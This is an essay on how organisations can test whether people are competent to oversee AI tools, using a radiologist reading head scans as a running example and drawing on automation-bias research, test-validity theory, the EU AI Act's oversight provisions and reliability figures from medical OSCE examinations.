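# Measuring whether a person can competently oversee an AI system

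## Oversight, competence and validity

Human oversight of AI means assigning people, called overseers, to watch what an AI system produces or does, and to correct, reject or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, schools, courts and banks use overseers where a wrong output could hurt someone, and the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people. To measure whether a person is competent to oversee a system, an organisation can draw on two older fields, which study how people behave when they work with automation and what conclusions a test score can justify.

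A radiologist in an emergency department reads CT scans of the head. An AI tool goes through each scan before she does, highlights regions that may show fresh bleeding and attaches a probability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this case to illustrate its framework for oversight and lists what can go wrong: a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or an unnecessary treatment.

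Her job as overseer has five parts. She has to understand the case, which means reading the scan well enough to hold a view of her own. She has to notice when the tool is wrong, and it can be wrong by highlighting harmless tissue or by leaving a bleed unmarked. Then she has to decide what to do about it, and act while it still matters to the patient. She also has to leave correct outputs alone. That last part is easy to forget, but a radiologist who overruled the tool on every scan would reject all of its mistakes and be no use to anyone. Any measure of her work therefore needs at least two figures: her catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects, and her false overrides, which are the correct outputs that she rejects or changes. (Formulas exist for combining the two.)

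Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Error detection is harder, because the overseer must notice inadequate behaviour while the system is still running and decide whether to override it. Synergy is harder still, because the person must rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, ideally so well that the two together outperform either alone. The radiologist's five tasks amount to synergy, so a test of whether she could manage during a software outage would miss most of them.

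### Four conditions, and who controls them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions an overseer must meet to serve that purpose.

The first is causal power, which means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If the hospital's software files the tool's finding whatever the radiologist enters, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a disconnected stop button. The second is epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, which means she can choose any course open to her and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so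 uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Someone can understand the system perfectly and still lack such intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites high rankings for people of colour.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so anyone who sets a pass mark has to decide.

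Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. A competent person, roughly, knows what to do and is able to do it. Such a person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well. Competence does not guarantee that the conditions are met, however, because other factors also affect them. Sterz and colleagues sort sixteen such factors into individual factors, technical design and environment. The table lists the factors in each group by condition, with a minus sign marking those that weaken the condition.

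| Condition | In the person | In the system's design | In the working environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | training, domain expertise | options to intervene, adaptability | time pressure (−) |
| Epistemic access | training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | adaptability, understandability, readable inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review | job design, independent thinking, accountability, time pressure (−) |
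| Self-control | training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | none listed | job design, accountability |
| Fitting intentions | training, conscientiousness, motivation, exhaustion (−), automation bias (−) | none listed | job design, accountability (helps or harms), role conflicts (−) |

Sterz and colleagues list "independent thinking" under the environment because an employer can arrange for overseers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer does not anchor them. They offer the sorting as a set of examples and concede that parts of it need considerable empirical research. Even so, every row has entries outside the person's column.

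If a radiologist working with an AI tool doesn't report a bleed, she may have failed to recognise it. She may also have recognised it but had no way to overrule the tool before the report went out, been allowed only forty seconds a scan, or been sixteen hours into a shift. Only the first of these is plainly a failure of competence. Exhaustion does impair the radiologist's own performance, but the roster usually causes it. Workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) show how much the set-up matters. Experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. If they had caught few errors, the time limit would have been at least as much to blame as their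 ability.

A poor overseer can also look competent. A radiologist who accepts whatever the tool highlights will have a spotless record as long as the tool is right.

Researchers who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, adopted the four conditions and discussed how to evaluate oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidate measures: whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and what the long-term outcomes are. These are sensible measures of the person, software and employer together. A hospital deciding about one radiologist needs to isolate her part, which it can do by giving different people the same interface, authority, time and cases, then measuring how their performance still differs. Test theorists call the ability that a test is meant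 to measure its construct. Here the construct is competence at overseeing a particular kind of AI system under stated conditions.

### Automation bias

People can fail at oversight by relying on an automated system's signals instead of checking for themselves. Researchers have long studied this failure, mostly in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when a cockpit computer takes over part of the monitoring. They and their colleagues used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

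The errors come in two forms. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The radiologist makes this error if she passes a scan as clear because the tool left a bleed unmarked. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. She makes this error if she reports a bleed because the tool highlighted a harmless shadow.

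*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, tracking a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to waypoints on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that all the other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted six times.

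Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. This comparison rules out the possibility that the events were simply hard to see, and an unaided baseline serves the same purpose in tests of overseers. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

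The aided students in the experiment did better overall, with about 89 per cent of responses correct against 84 per cent for unaided students, because the aid was usually right. A single total would have hidden that they were missing events which unaided students almost never missed, so a test of an overseer has to report performance on the AI's errors separately. The aided students also underrated the aid, estimating that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent, yet they still relied on it. This is a reason to doubt that a questionnaire about trust in AI could replace watching people work.

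The participants were undergraduates who had done two practice runs and had no passengers to keep safe. But Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots of modern computerised cockpits opportunities to make the same two errors, and the pilots made them too.

Automation bias is less clearly a trait of the person than its place in the table suggests. Sterz and colleagues themselves point out that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" misdescribes the causes of such errors and encourages employers to respond with training, which addresses only some of those causes. A radiologist's rate of omission errors therefore depends on both her and the reliability of her tool, and an examiner who changes the tool should expect the rate to change.

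### What a score can justify

Suppose the hospital builds a test of forty scans, each shown with the tool's output. The examiners have deliberately made some of the outputs wrong. The test is scored from 0 to 100, and the radiologist gets 80. Validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support what the hospital concludes from that score and what it does as a result.

Validity therefore belongs to the meaning of a test's scores, and to the actions which that meaning implies, rather than to the test itself. The psychologist Samuel Messick defined it this way in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), and most later writers start from his definition. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain the idea to medical teachers using the PSA blood test, which gives consistent results and is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer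 widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, the test leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. But the test remains useful for following patients after treatment.

The radiologist's score of 80 might likewise be a good enough reason to offer her more practice but far too weak a reason to bar her from night shifts. The hospital would also learn almost nothing from it about how she would oversee a different tool on mammograms, because validity evidence, strictly speaking, covers only the purpose, setting and group of people from which it came.

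Researchers disagree about whether "validity" should cover both the meaning of a score and its use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the two need separate justification, by different methods. Shepard (2016) argues that a test's purpose shapes its design from the start, so researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. Whichever definition it uses, the hospital has to show both that a score of 80 reflects skill at catching the tool's errors and that acting on that score is a good idea. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the second.

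Messick named two threats to the meaning of a score. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out an important part of the ability. An oversight test in which every AI output was wrong would have this defect, because a candidate could get full marks by rejecting everything. The examiners would learn nothing about whether she accepts correct outputs.

The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that candidates' scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It can make a test too easy for some people. If the examiners drew their false highlights by hand, and the outlines looked slightly rougher than the tool's own, an observant candidate could find the planted errors without reading the scans. It can also make a test too hard, as when a radiologist loses time because she has never used the viewing software. Messick thought realistic simulations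 were especially prone to this problem because they contain many incidental cues that people may respond to.

People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant, and for overseers the hardest thing to classify is skill at the underlying task. A very good reader of head scans may catch the tool's errors while barely glancing at its output, which could count as oversight or only as radiology. Messick's criterion is whether there is a compelling argument that the skill belongs to the construct. There is one here, because understanding the case is the first of the radiologist's five tasks and domain expertise appears twice in the table. But a hospital that wants to know whether a radiologist holds on to her judgement when the tool contradicts it must compare her aided and unaided readings, because the aided score alone reflects both this and her skill at reading scans.

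### From a performance to a decision

Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned these concerns into a procedure. Whoever proposes to use a score first states every claim linking the candidate's performance to the decision about her, then looks for evidence on each. The claims form a chain of four inferences, and an examination for overseers would need support for all four.

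1. Scoring: the examiners must show that the marks capture what the candidate did with each output, so that a lucky rejection does not earn the same as a reasoned one.
2. Generalization: they must show that another set of scans and errors from the same range would have given her much the same score.
3. Extrapolation: they must show that people who catch wrong outputs in the test also catch them on an ordinary shift.
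4. Decision: they must show that acting on the score, for instance by letting only those above the pass mark work with the tool, does more good than harm.

Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, note that health professions researchers often use this four-step model, but argue that it is limited in what each step entails. The model is still convenient for locating a weakness.

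Reliability, for example, belongs mainly to the second step. It is the extent to which scores would stay the same if the cases, the examiners or the occasion changed, and short tests are often unreliable. Suppose a radiologist catches two in three wrong outputs over the long run and takes a test containing six. If each catch is independent of the others, she will catch all six about 9 per cent of the time and two or fewer about 10 per cent of the time. Her score could therefore be very high on one day and very low on another with no change in her ability.

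A score that unstable cannot support any conclusion about her, and even a stable score may not support the right one. A fifty-question quiz on how neural networks work could rank the same radiologists in the same order every time they took it, but that order might be unrelated to who notices an unmarked bleed. The quiz would then be reliable, but there would be no support for using it to choose overseers. Cook and Hatala warn that even abundant evidence of reliability does not remove the need for the other kinds of evidence.

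Kane, Crooks and Cohen advised validators to give most attention to the weakest part of a validity argument, since the whole is "only as strong as its weakest link" (quoted in Lane, 1999). In a test of overseers, the weakest part is likely to be the extrapolation from test performance to performance on the job. Medical educators have long used Miller's pyramid to rank examinations by how close they come to real practice, and a simulation with real scans and a real tool would rank well above a quiz. It would still differ from the job, because examination candidates know that there are errors to find and look for them, while on the ward the tool may be right for hours at a stretch.

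## What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

European law will soon require the radiologist's hospital to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, but it does not specify how to judge competence. The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include education, hiring and credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. A tool that reads head scans would normally belong to this second group, as a medical device.

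The Act divides the work between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

Article 14 mainly covers the system, which the provider must design so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider does this either by building oversight measures into the system or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise what the overseer should then be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs correctly, disregard or override them when necessary, and stop the system safely.

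Article 14 covers most of the radiologist's five tasks, but it leaves out the duty to let correct outputs stand. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023), the European Parliament had proposed a similar duty in an amendment, which was not to interfere where this would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final article has no such clause, so an examiner who worked only from it might never count false overrides.

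Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Authority corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and competence and training help the overseer gain epistemic access. Support could cover time and staffing. Nothing in the phrase corresponds to fitting intentions. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital may decide how to choose its overseers.

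Article 26 lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough to prove both. But the Act does not define the competence it requires. Laux noted that the draft specified no qualifications or certifications for overseers, and conceded that a law covering every sector might not be able to do more until standards existed. The Parliament wanted overseers to be "properly qualified", but those words are not in Article 26. In November 2026, McClune (2026) was still complaining in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says how to meet the requirement or enforce it.

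The split also divides the knowledge needed for any serious test of the radiologist's competence. The software company can explain where its tool tends to fail, but only the hospital knows her well, and it may know very little about the tool's errors. Neither article requires the two organisations to build a test together.

### The law after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act without changing their wording, and it rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy.

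| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: take measures to support AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not | Since 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14: make the system possible to oversee | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 26: assign competent overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

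The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the amending regulation, they were delayed because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

If a high-risk system is already on the market by the relevant new date, the high-risk duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. This depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the model first went on sale in 2027 and its design has not changed. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

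For some Annex I products, the European Union may also limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where sector law already gives equal protection. These articles include the provider's duty in Article 14 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26 to assign competent people.

Article 4 changed more. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A new sentence adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a move from a duty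 of result to a duty of effort.

An employer can now satisfy Article 4 without finding out what anyone has learned. Article 26, however, requires overseers to have the necessary competence, which paying for courses doesn't guarantee. If a hospital filed its literacy training as proof of competence, it would show only that it had tried to teach its overseers.

The European Commission must write guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. The draft guidelines it published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on the obligations themselves is to follow.

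### Why awareness is hard to test

Under the Act, the overseer should remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. An examiner can easily check whether the radiologist knows about this tendency by asking her to define automation bias, give an example and explain how she guards against it. But she may answer sincerely in the morning and still cause harm that afternoon by over-relying on the tool, for example if she moves on from her sixtieth scan because the tool has marked nothing.

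Skitka told the students in her flight experiment that the aid could be wrong, so they would presumably have passed a quiz on that point, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. In another experiment, physicians trained in AI literacy also followed wrong AI advice.

A person can also behave well without being aware of automation bias. A radiologist who has never heard the term may read each scan before she looks at the tool's output because her first supervisor taught her to. She would fail a quiz on automation bias, even though she does what the law's drafters presumably hoped for.

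More awareness can also make an overseer worse. Suppose a radiologist sees 100 outputs, ten of them wrong. Before a warning about automation bias, she rejects five of the wrong outputs and two of the 90 correct ones. After the warning, she rejects seven of the wrong outputs and 20 of the correct ones. She is more wary and catches two more errors, but she also rejects 18 more correct outputs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake harms patients, and an examiner can't determine that from the phrase "remain aware".

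An examiner who wants evidence of the behaviour has to show the overseer some wrong outputs from the AI system, see what she does with them, and compare the result with how she performs without the system.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between two extremes. At the less demanding extreme, an auditor goes through a checklist based on Article 14. Their example items are that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" AI outputs, that she has been adequately trained to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and that there is a stop button.

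An auditor could tick all three items without watching the radiologist read a scan. The overtrust item records something the employer did to the overseer, so a signed slide deck would satisfy it. The training item does mention understanding, but an auditor working from paperwork can confirm only that the radiologist took the course. The stop button item concerns the equipment.

Langer and colleagues recognise that such a list may not reduce the risks the Act addresses. They also doubt that anyone could complete it, because one could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as which skills the overseer needs or how many hours she may spend on the task. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check and whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

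Experiments with the real overseers are among the more expensive methods. The overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override inadequate decisions. Researchers can also compare oversight designs, for example by varying the kind of explanation the system gives overseers.

These studies produce evidence about behaviour, but planning, running and interpreting them takes training in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and reliable conclusions often require several studies, perhaps with meta-analyses that combine them. Nobody has settled whether an organisation should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For a hospital whose supplier updates the tool every few months, the answer could determine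 the total cost.

Testing an individual is even harder than testing an oversight arrangement. Suppose 30 radiologists each see six wrong outputs, and as a group they catch two-thirds of them. The hospital has 180 observations, so the standard error of the group's catch rate (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because the radiologists differ from one another. For each radiologist, it has only six observations and a standard error of about 19 points. The hospital could learn something useful about the interface from this study and still not know which of the 30 should work with it. Article 26 concerns the people the hospital assigns, and a good group average does not show that each of them is competent.

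Langer and colleagues call for combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist does not give clear enough results. This would save money, but unclear results seem the wrong basis for deciding whom to test. An overseer who relies too much on a dependable tool will often have clear paperwork because she has attended the course, signed the form and knows where the stop button is. It would be safer to choose who takes a practical test based on the possible harm, and to use the checklist for what paperwork can establish, such as whether she has the authority to override the tool.

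Some requirements are hard to test with either approach. To plant an error, the examiner must know the correct answer in advance. This is possible for a bleed on a scan, at least when later scans confirm it. It is often impossible for an unfair rejection by a hiring system, because fairness has several definitions and, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out, no system can satisfy all of them at once. They also warn that without testable standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, since its owner can always justify it afterwards as the best available.

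### The draft standards

Two standards could fill part of this gap. Neither, as drafted, appears to set a general competence test for overseers.

The international guidance on human oversight is ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which covers human control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types. It came out as a draft in November 2025, and the German public comment period ran until 16 February 2026. As a guidance document, it can recommend good practice but does not set a pass mark for auditors to apply.

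The European draft, prEN 18229-3, matters more for the Act. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, had already issued its own recommendations for use until the standard is ready, in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

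The contents list from DIN groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists clauses on how quickly people must react, on overload, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. Two consecutive clauses are headed "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Both start on the same page as the clause that follows them, so the draft cannot contain a long test protocol.

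That clause is still the closest either standard comes to a test of behaviour. But BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The software company would most naturally do such testing, and could try out its interface on a sample of users, but the hospital would still have to find out whether its own radiologist can oversee the system competently. The only heading on reviewers' competency comes under remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as their faces.

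### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

British data protection law, by contrast, has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, meaning those in which no human was meaningfully involved. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Someone who merely applies the system's result is not meaningfully involved.

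This resembles Article 26, but a British employer whose managers fail the test may keep the automated process if it applies the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Deployers of high-risk systems under the AI Act do not have that option and must assign a competent overseer.

The ICO applied its test to recruitment tools that score job applicants. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that their managers made the decisions and the tools only supported them, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button to reject.

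The manager in this example would do well on a checklist. They have been trained, they can see each candidate's answers, and they could presumably move a red candidate forward. They may also be a very good judge of applicants, which a formal examination would confirm. But they are not in the habit of using that judgement on the red candidates, and the pressure of many applications makes the habit harder to keep.

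The ICO therefore looks at each decision about each candidate, and finds that one hiring round can contain both meaningful involvement and rubber-stamping. An average across the manager's decisions would hide this. A record of almost never overturning red scores would hide it too, because the tool might be right about nearly all of those candidates. The employer would have to know how the manager treats a good candidate whom the tool has wrongly marked red. The ICO has suggested using "mystery shopping" to check reviewers.

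## The structured clinical examination in medicine

In some assessments of doctors, a person trained to play a patient attends an ordinary consultation and scores the doctor, who doesn't know which patient was the actor. Medical students also see trained actors, but knowingly, in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of timed stations and do a piece of clinical work at each, and every candidate gets the same tasks. Medical schools have run OSCEs for almost fifty years, long enough for researchers to work out how many stations a fair judgement needs and whether the scores predict how doctors later behave.

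### From the long case to timed stations

For much of the twentieth century, examiners relied on an unstructured oral examination and a "long case", in which they assessed the student on a single patient (Rangiah, 2026, *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*). Some schools added a few short cases on specialties that the long case had missed. The result depended heavily on luck, because a student who drew a familiar illness and lenient examiners could pass while an equally good student failed. The examiners usually did not watch the student question the patient, so they marked the student's conclusions without seeing how the student had reached them.

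Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a structured alternative in 1975. Fergus Gleeson joined Harden in Dundee that year and coined the name OSCE. He tells the history in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026).

In the 1975 version, students spent five minutes at each of 16 stations on the hospital wards. At one station, a student might read an instruction to listen to a patient's heart for signs of a damaged valve. An examiner watched and ticked off items on a checklist that the panel had agreed in advance, such as turning the patient onto the left side and listening at the neck. At the next station, the student answered multiple-choice questions about what they had found. A full circuit took 85 minutes, and two circuits covered 32 students in a morning.

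Harden's group put the questions at a separate station so that students saw them only after leaving the patient and could not use them as hints about what to look for. An examination for overseers needs the same precaution. If an examiner asks the radiologist whether the highlighted region on the left is really a bleed, she learns from the question where to look. She should finish reading the scan and file her report before anyone asks her about it.

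At some stations an actor replaced the patient. At one, a doctor the students had never met played a 23-year-old nurse with asthma, following a written brief so that every student heard the same story. The equivalent in a test of AI oversight is a fixed set of recorded outputs. If candidates used the live tool, an update between the morning and afternoon sittings could give the two groups different errors to catch.

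The separate marks also showed why people failed. Of seven students who failed one early examination, three were weak throughout, two had trouble recognising and interpreting findings, one examined patients badly and one was weak only on the heart. A hospital would want similar detail about its overseers, since a radiologist who doesn't notice errors needs different help from one who notices them and lets them through.

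The first examination called an OSCE took place in June 1977, when Dundee put more than 100 final-year surgery students through 20 stations in one morning. Gleeson recalls an examiner who complained of "intellectual boredom" at filling in checklists, and some institutions found the organisation and expense a serious obstacle. The United States has since dropped the clinical skills part of its licensing examination, which consisted of twelve 15-minute encounters.

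### Miller's pyramid

An OSCE tests what a candidate can do under examination conditions. The medical educator George Miller gave teachers a way to place it among other kinds of test in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990). His pyramid has four levels, and the overseeing radiologist could face a test at any of them:

- **Knows.** She can define automation bias and state how often the tool misses a bleed.
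- **Knows how.** Given a written case in which the tool has highlighted a harmless shadow, she can explain what she would check and what she would do.
- **Shows how.** In a simulated reading session, she rejects the false highlight and reports the scan correctly.
- **Does.** She does the same on an ordinary shift.

An OSCE reaches the third level. Norcini (2003) stresses in *Work based assessment* that the top level concerns what happens in practice, not in an artificial test.

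Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) argue in *Assessing professional competence* that the pyramid should not be read as a ranking from worst tests to best, because a test at any level can be close to the real job or remote from it. The early OSCEs split clinical work into short, separate skills that no doctor practises in isolation. A paper question that shows a radiologist a scan, the tool's output and the patient's symptoms, then asks what she would report, may reveal more about her oversight than a realistic simulator in which she only has to find the override button. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method could capture medical practice.

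### Case specificity

In the 1960s, before the OSCE, medical educators tried to measure clinical reasoning with patient management problems, which were elaborate written simulations of medical work. The candidate chose step by step what to ask, which tests to order and how to treat the patient. Examiners scored the sequence of choices as well as the result, expecting a good reasoner to choose well whatever the case.

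In the simulations, a candidate's performance on one problem poorly predicted performance on the next, even when both came from the same field of medicine. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, call this one of the best-documented findings in the assessment literature and report that researchers later found it with practically every method of testing. The simulations were also poor at telling experts from novices.

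*Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978), a collection of studies of clinical reasoning, gave the usual explanation for this problem, which is that competence may be specific to particular cases, so no general approach guarantees even adequate performance across a field. Elstein called this case specificity.

*Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (1981) compared students at several stages of training with a group of practising doctors. Diagnoses and treatment plans improved with training, but most measures of how participants reasoned were unrelated to it. The one measure of reasoning that did improve was the content of their hypotheses, meaning which illnesses they thought of. Norman's review *Research in clinical reasoning* likewise found little evidence for a general reasoning skill that doctors carry from case to case.

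Rencic (2020) notes in *Clinical reasoning performance assessment* that clinicians' results correlate poorly from one occasion to another, even when the patient's findings and diagnosis stay the same. Something about the setting or the conversation changes what clinicians do.

These findings give reason to doubt that "critical thinking about AI" can be measured once and the result relied on everywhere. A radiologist who rejects a tool's false highlight over a calcified blood vessel has shown that she can recognise calcification, but she may still miss a thin bleed along the skull that the tool has left unmarked. These studies did not involve AI systems, so the effect could be smaller for overseers, but an examiner should have evidence before assuming that it is.

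### How many stations it takes

Examiners can remedy case specificity by using more cases, and they can calculate how many they need. If a candidate's mark at a station reflects her ability plus luck, including which case she got, reliability is the share of the variation in candidates' marks that comes from differences in ability. At a station with a reliability of 0.10, ability accounts for 10% of the variation and luck for the other 90%.

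Now average her marks over ten stations. Her ability is the same at all of them, so it still contributes one part. The luck partly cancels out, and its contribution falls from nine parts to nine-tenths of a part. The reliability of the average is therefore 1 divided by 1.9, or about 0.53. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which *r* is the reliability of one station and *k* is the number of stations:

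*reliability of k stations = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

With 36 stations, luck contributes 9/36 of a part, or 0.25, so the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth note that assessors often treat 0.80 as the minimum, and that a licensing examination needs higher reliability.

The difference between a reliability of 0.53 and one of 0.80 matters a good deal to candidates. If everyone sat two versions of the examination and scores followed a normal distribution, a reliability of 0.53 would mean that about 68 per cent of those in the bottom half the first time would be there again the second time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a reliability of 0.80, the figure would be about 80 per cent.

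The formula assumes that the stations are equally informative and that luck at one station is unrelated to luck at another. If the same severe examiner marks a candidate at every station, the severity lowers every score instead of averaging out. Examiners disagree, which is one reason an OSCE normally has a different examiner at each station.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth used estimates of this kind to compare test formats by hours of testing time. The table gives some of their 2005 figures, corrected where van der Vleuten's 2018 slides, *The assessment of Professional Competence*, give a different value. (The 2005 version prints 0.93 for four hours of multiple choice, but the slides and the Spearman-Brown formula both give 0.87.) The last column applies the same formula to the one-hour figure.

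| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | Hours needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short oral examination after watching the candidate with a real patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.0 |
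| Patient management problem | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 7.1 |

Each row comes from a single study, and the studies had different designs, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against concluding that one format is best. Surprisingly, the long case, which the OSCE replaced, looks about as reliable as the OSCE for the same amount of testing time. The problem was that a student usually got only one long case. The OSCE's inventors relied on objectivity and standard procedures, but reliability improved mostly because short stations let each student meet more cases and more examiners. A subjective test can be reliable if it samples enough of both, and objectivity doesn't guarantee reliability without that sampling.

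Van der Vleuten and colleagues put the minimum testing time at three to four hours. *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, by Newble, also identifies the need for long examinations as a particular concern with the OSCE. The assumed reliability of 0.10 for one station is not especially pessimistic. If an hour holds twelve five-minute stations and has a reliability of 0.54, each station has a reliability of about 0.09.

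Reliability is harder to achieve in an examination of overseers, because some of the AI outputs have to be correct. If a quarter of the 36 stations contain an error, the hospital has nine stations from which to estimate the radiologist's catch rate. With a reliability of 0.10 each, the nine together reach 0.50. To raise the reliability of the catch rate alone to 0.80 with the same proportion of errors, the hospital would need 144 stations, which would take twelve hours at five minutes each.

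A hospital will not examine a radiologist for twelve hours, but it could shorten the tasks, since she can read many scans in the time a medical student takes to question one patient. It could raise the proportion of errors, although a candidate who meets errors constantly will check more carefully than she would at work. Or it could use the results only for decisions where some mistakes are acceptable, such as who gets more practice.

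### Examination scores and later complaints

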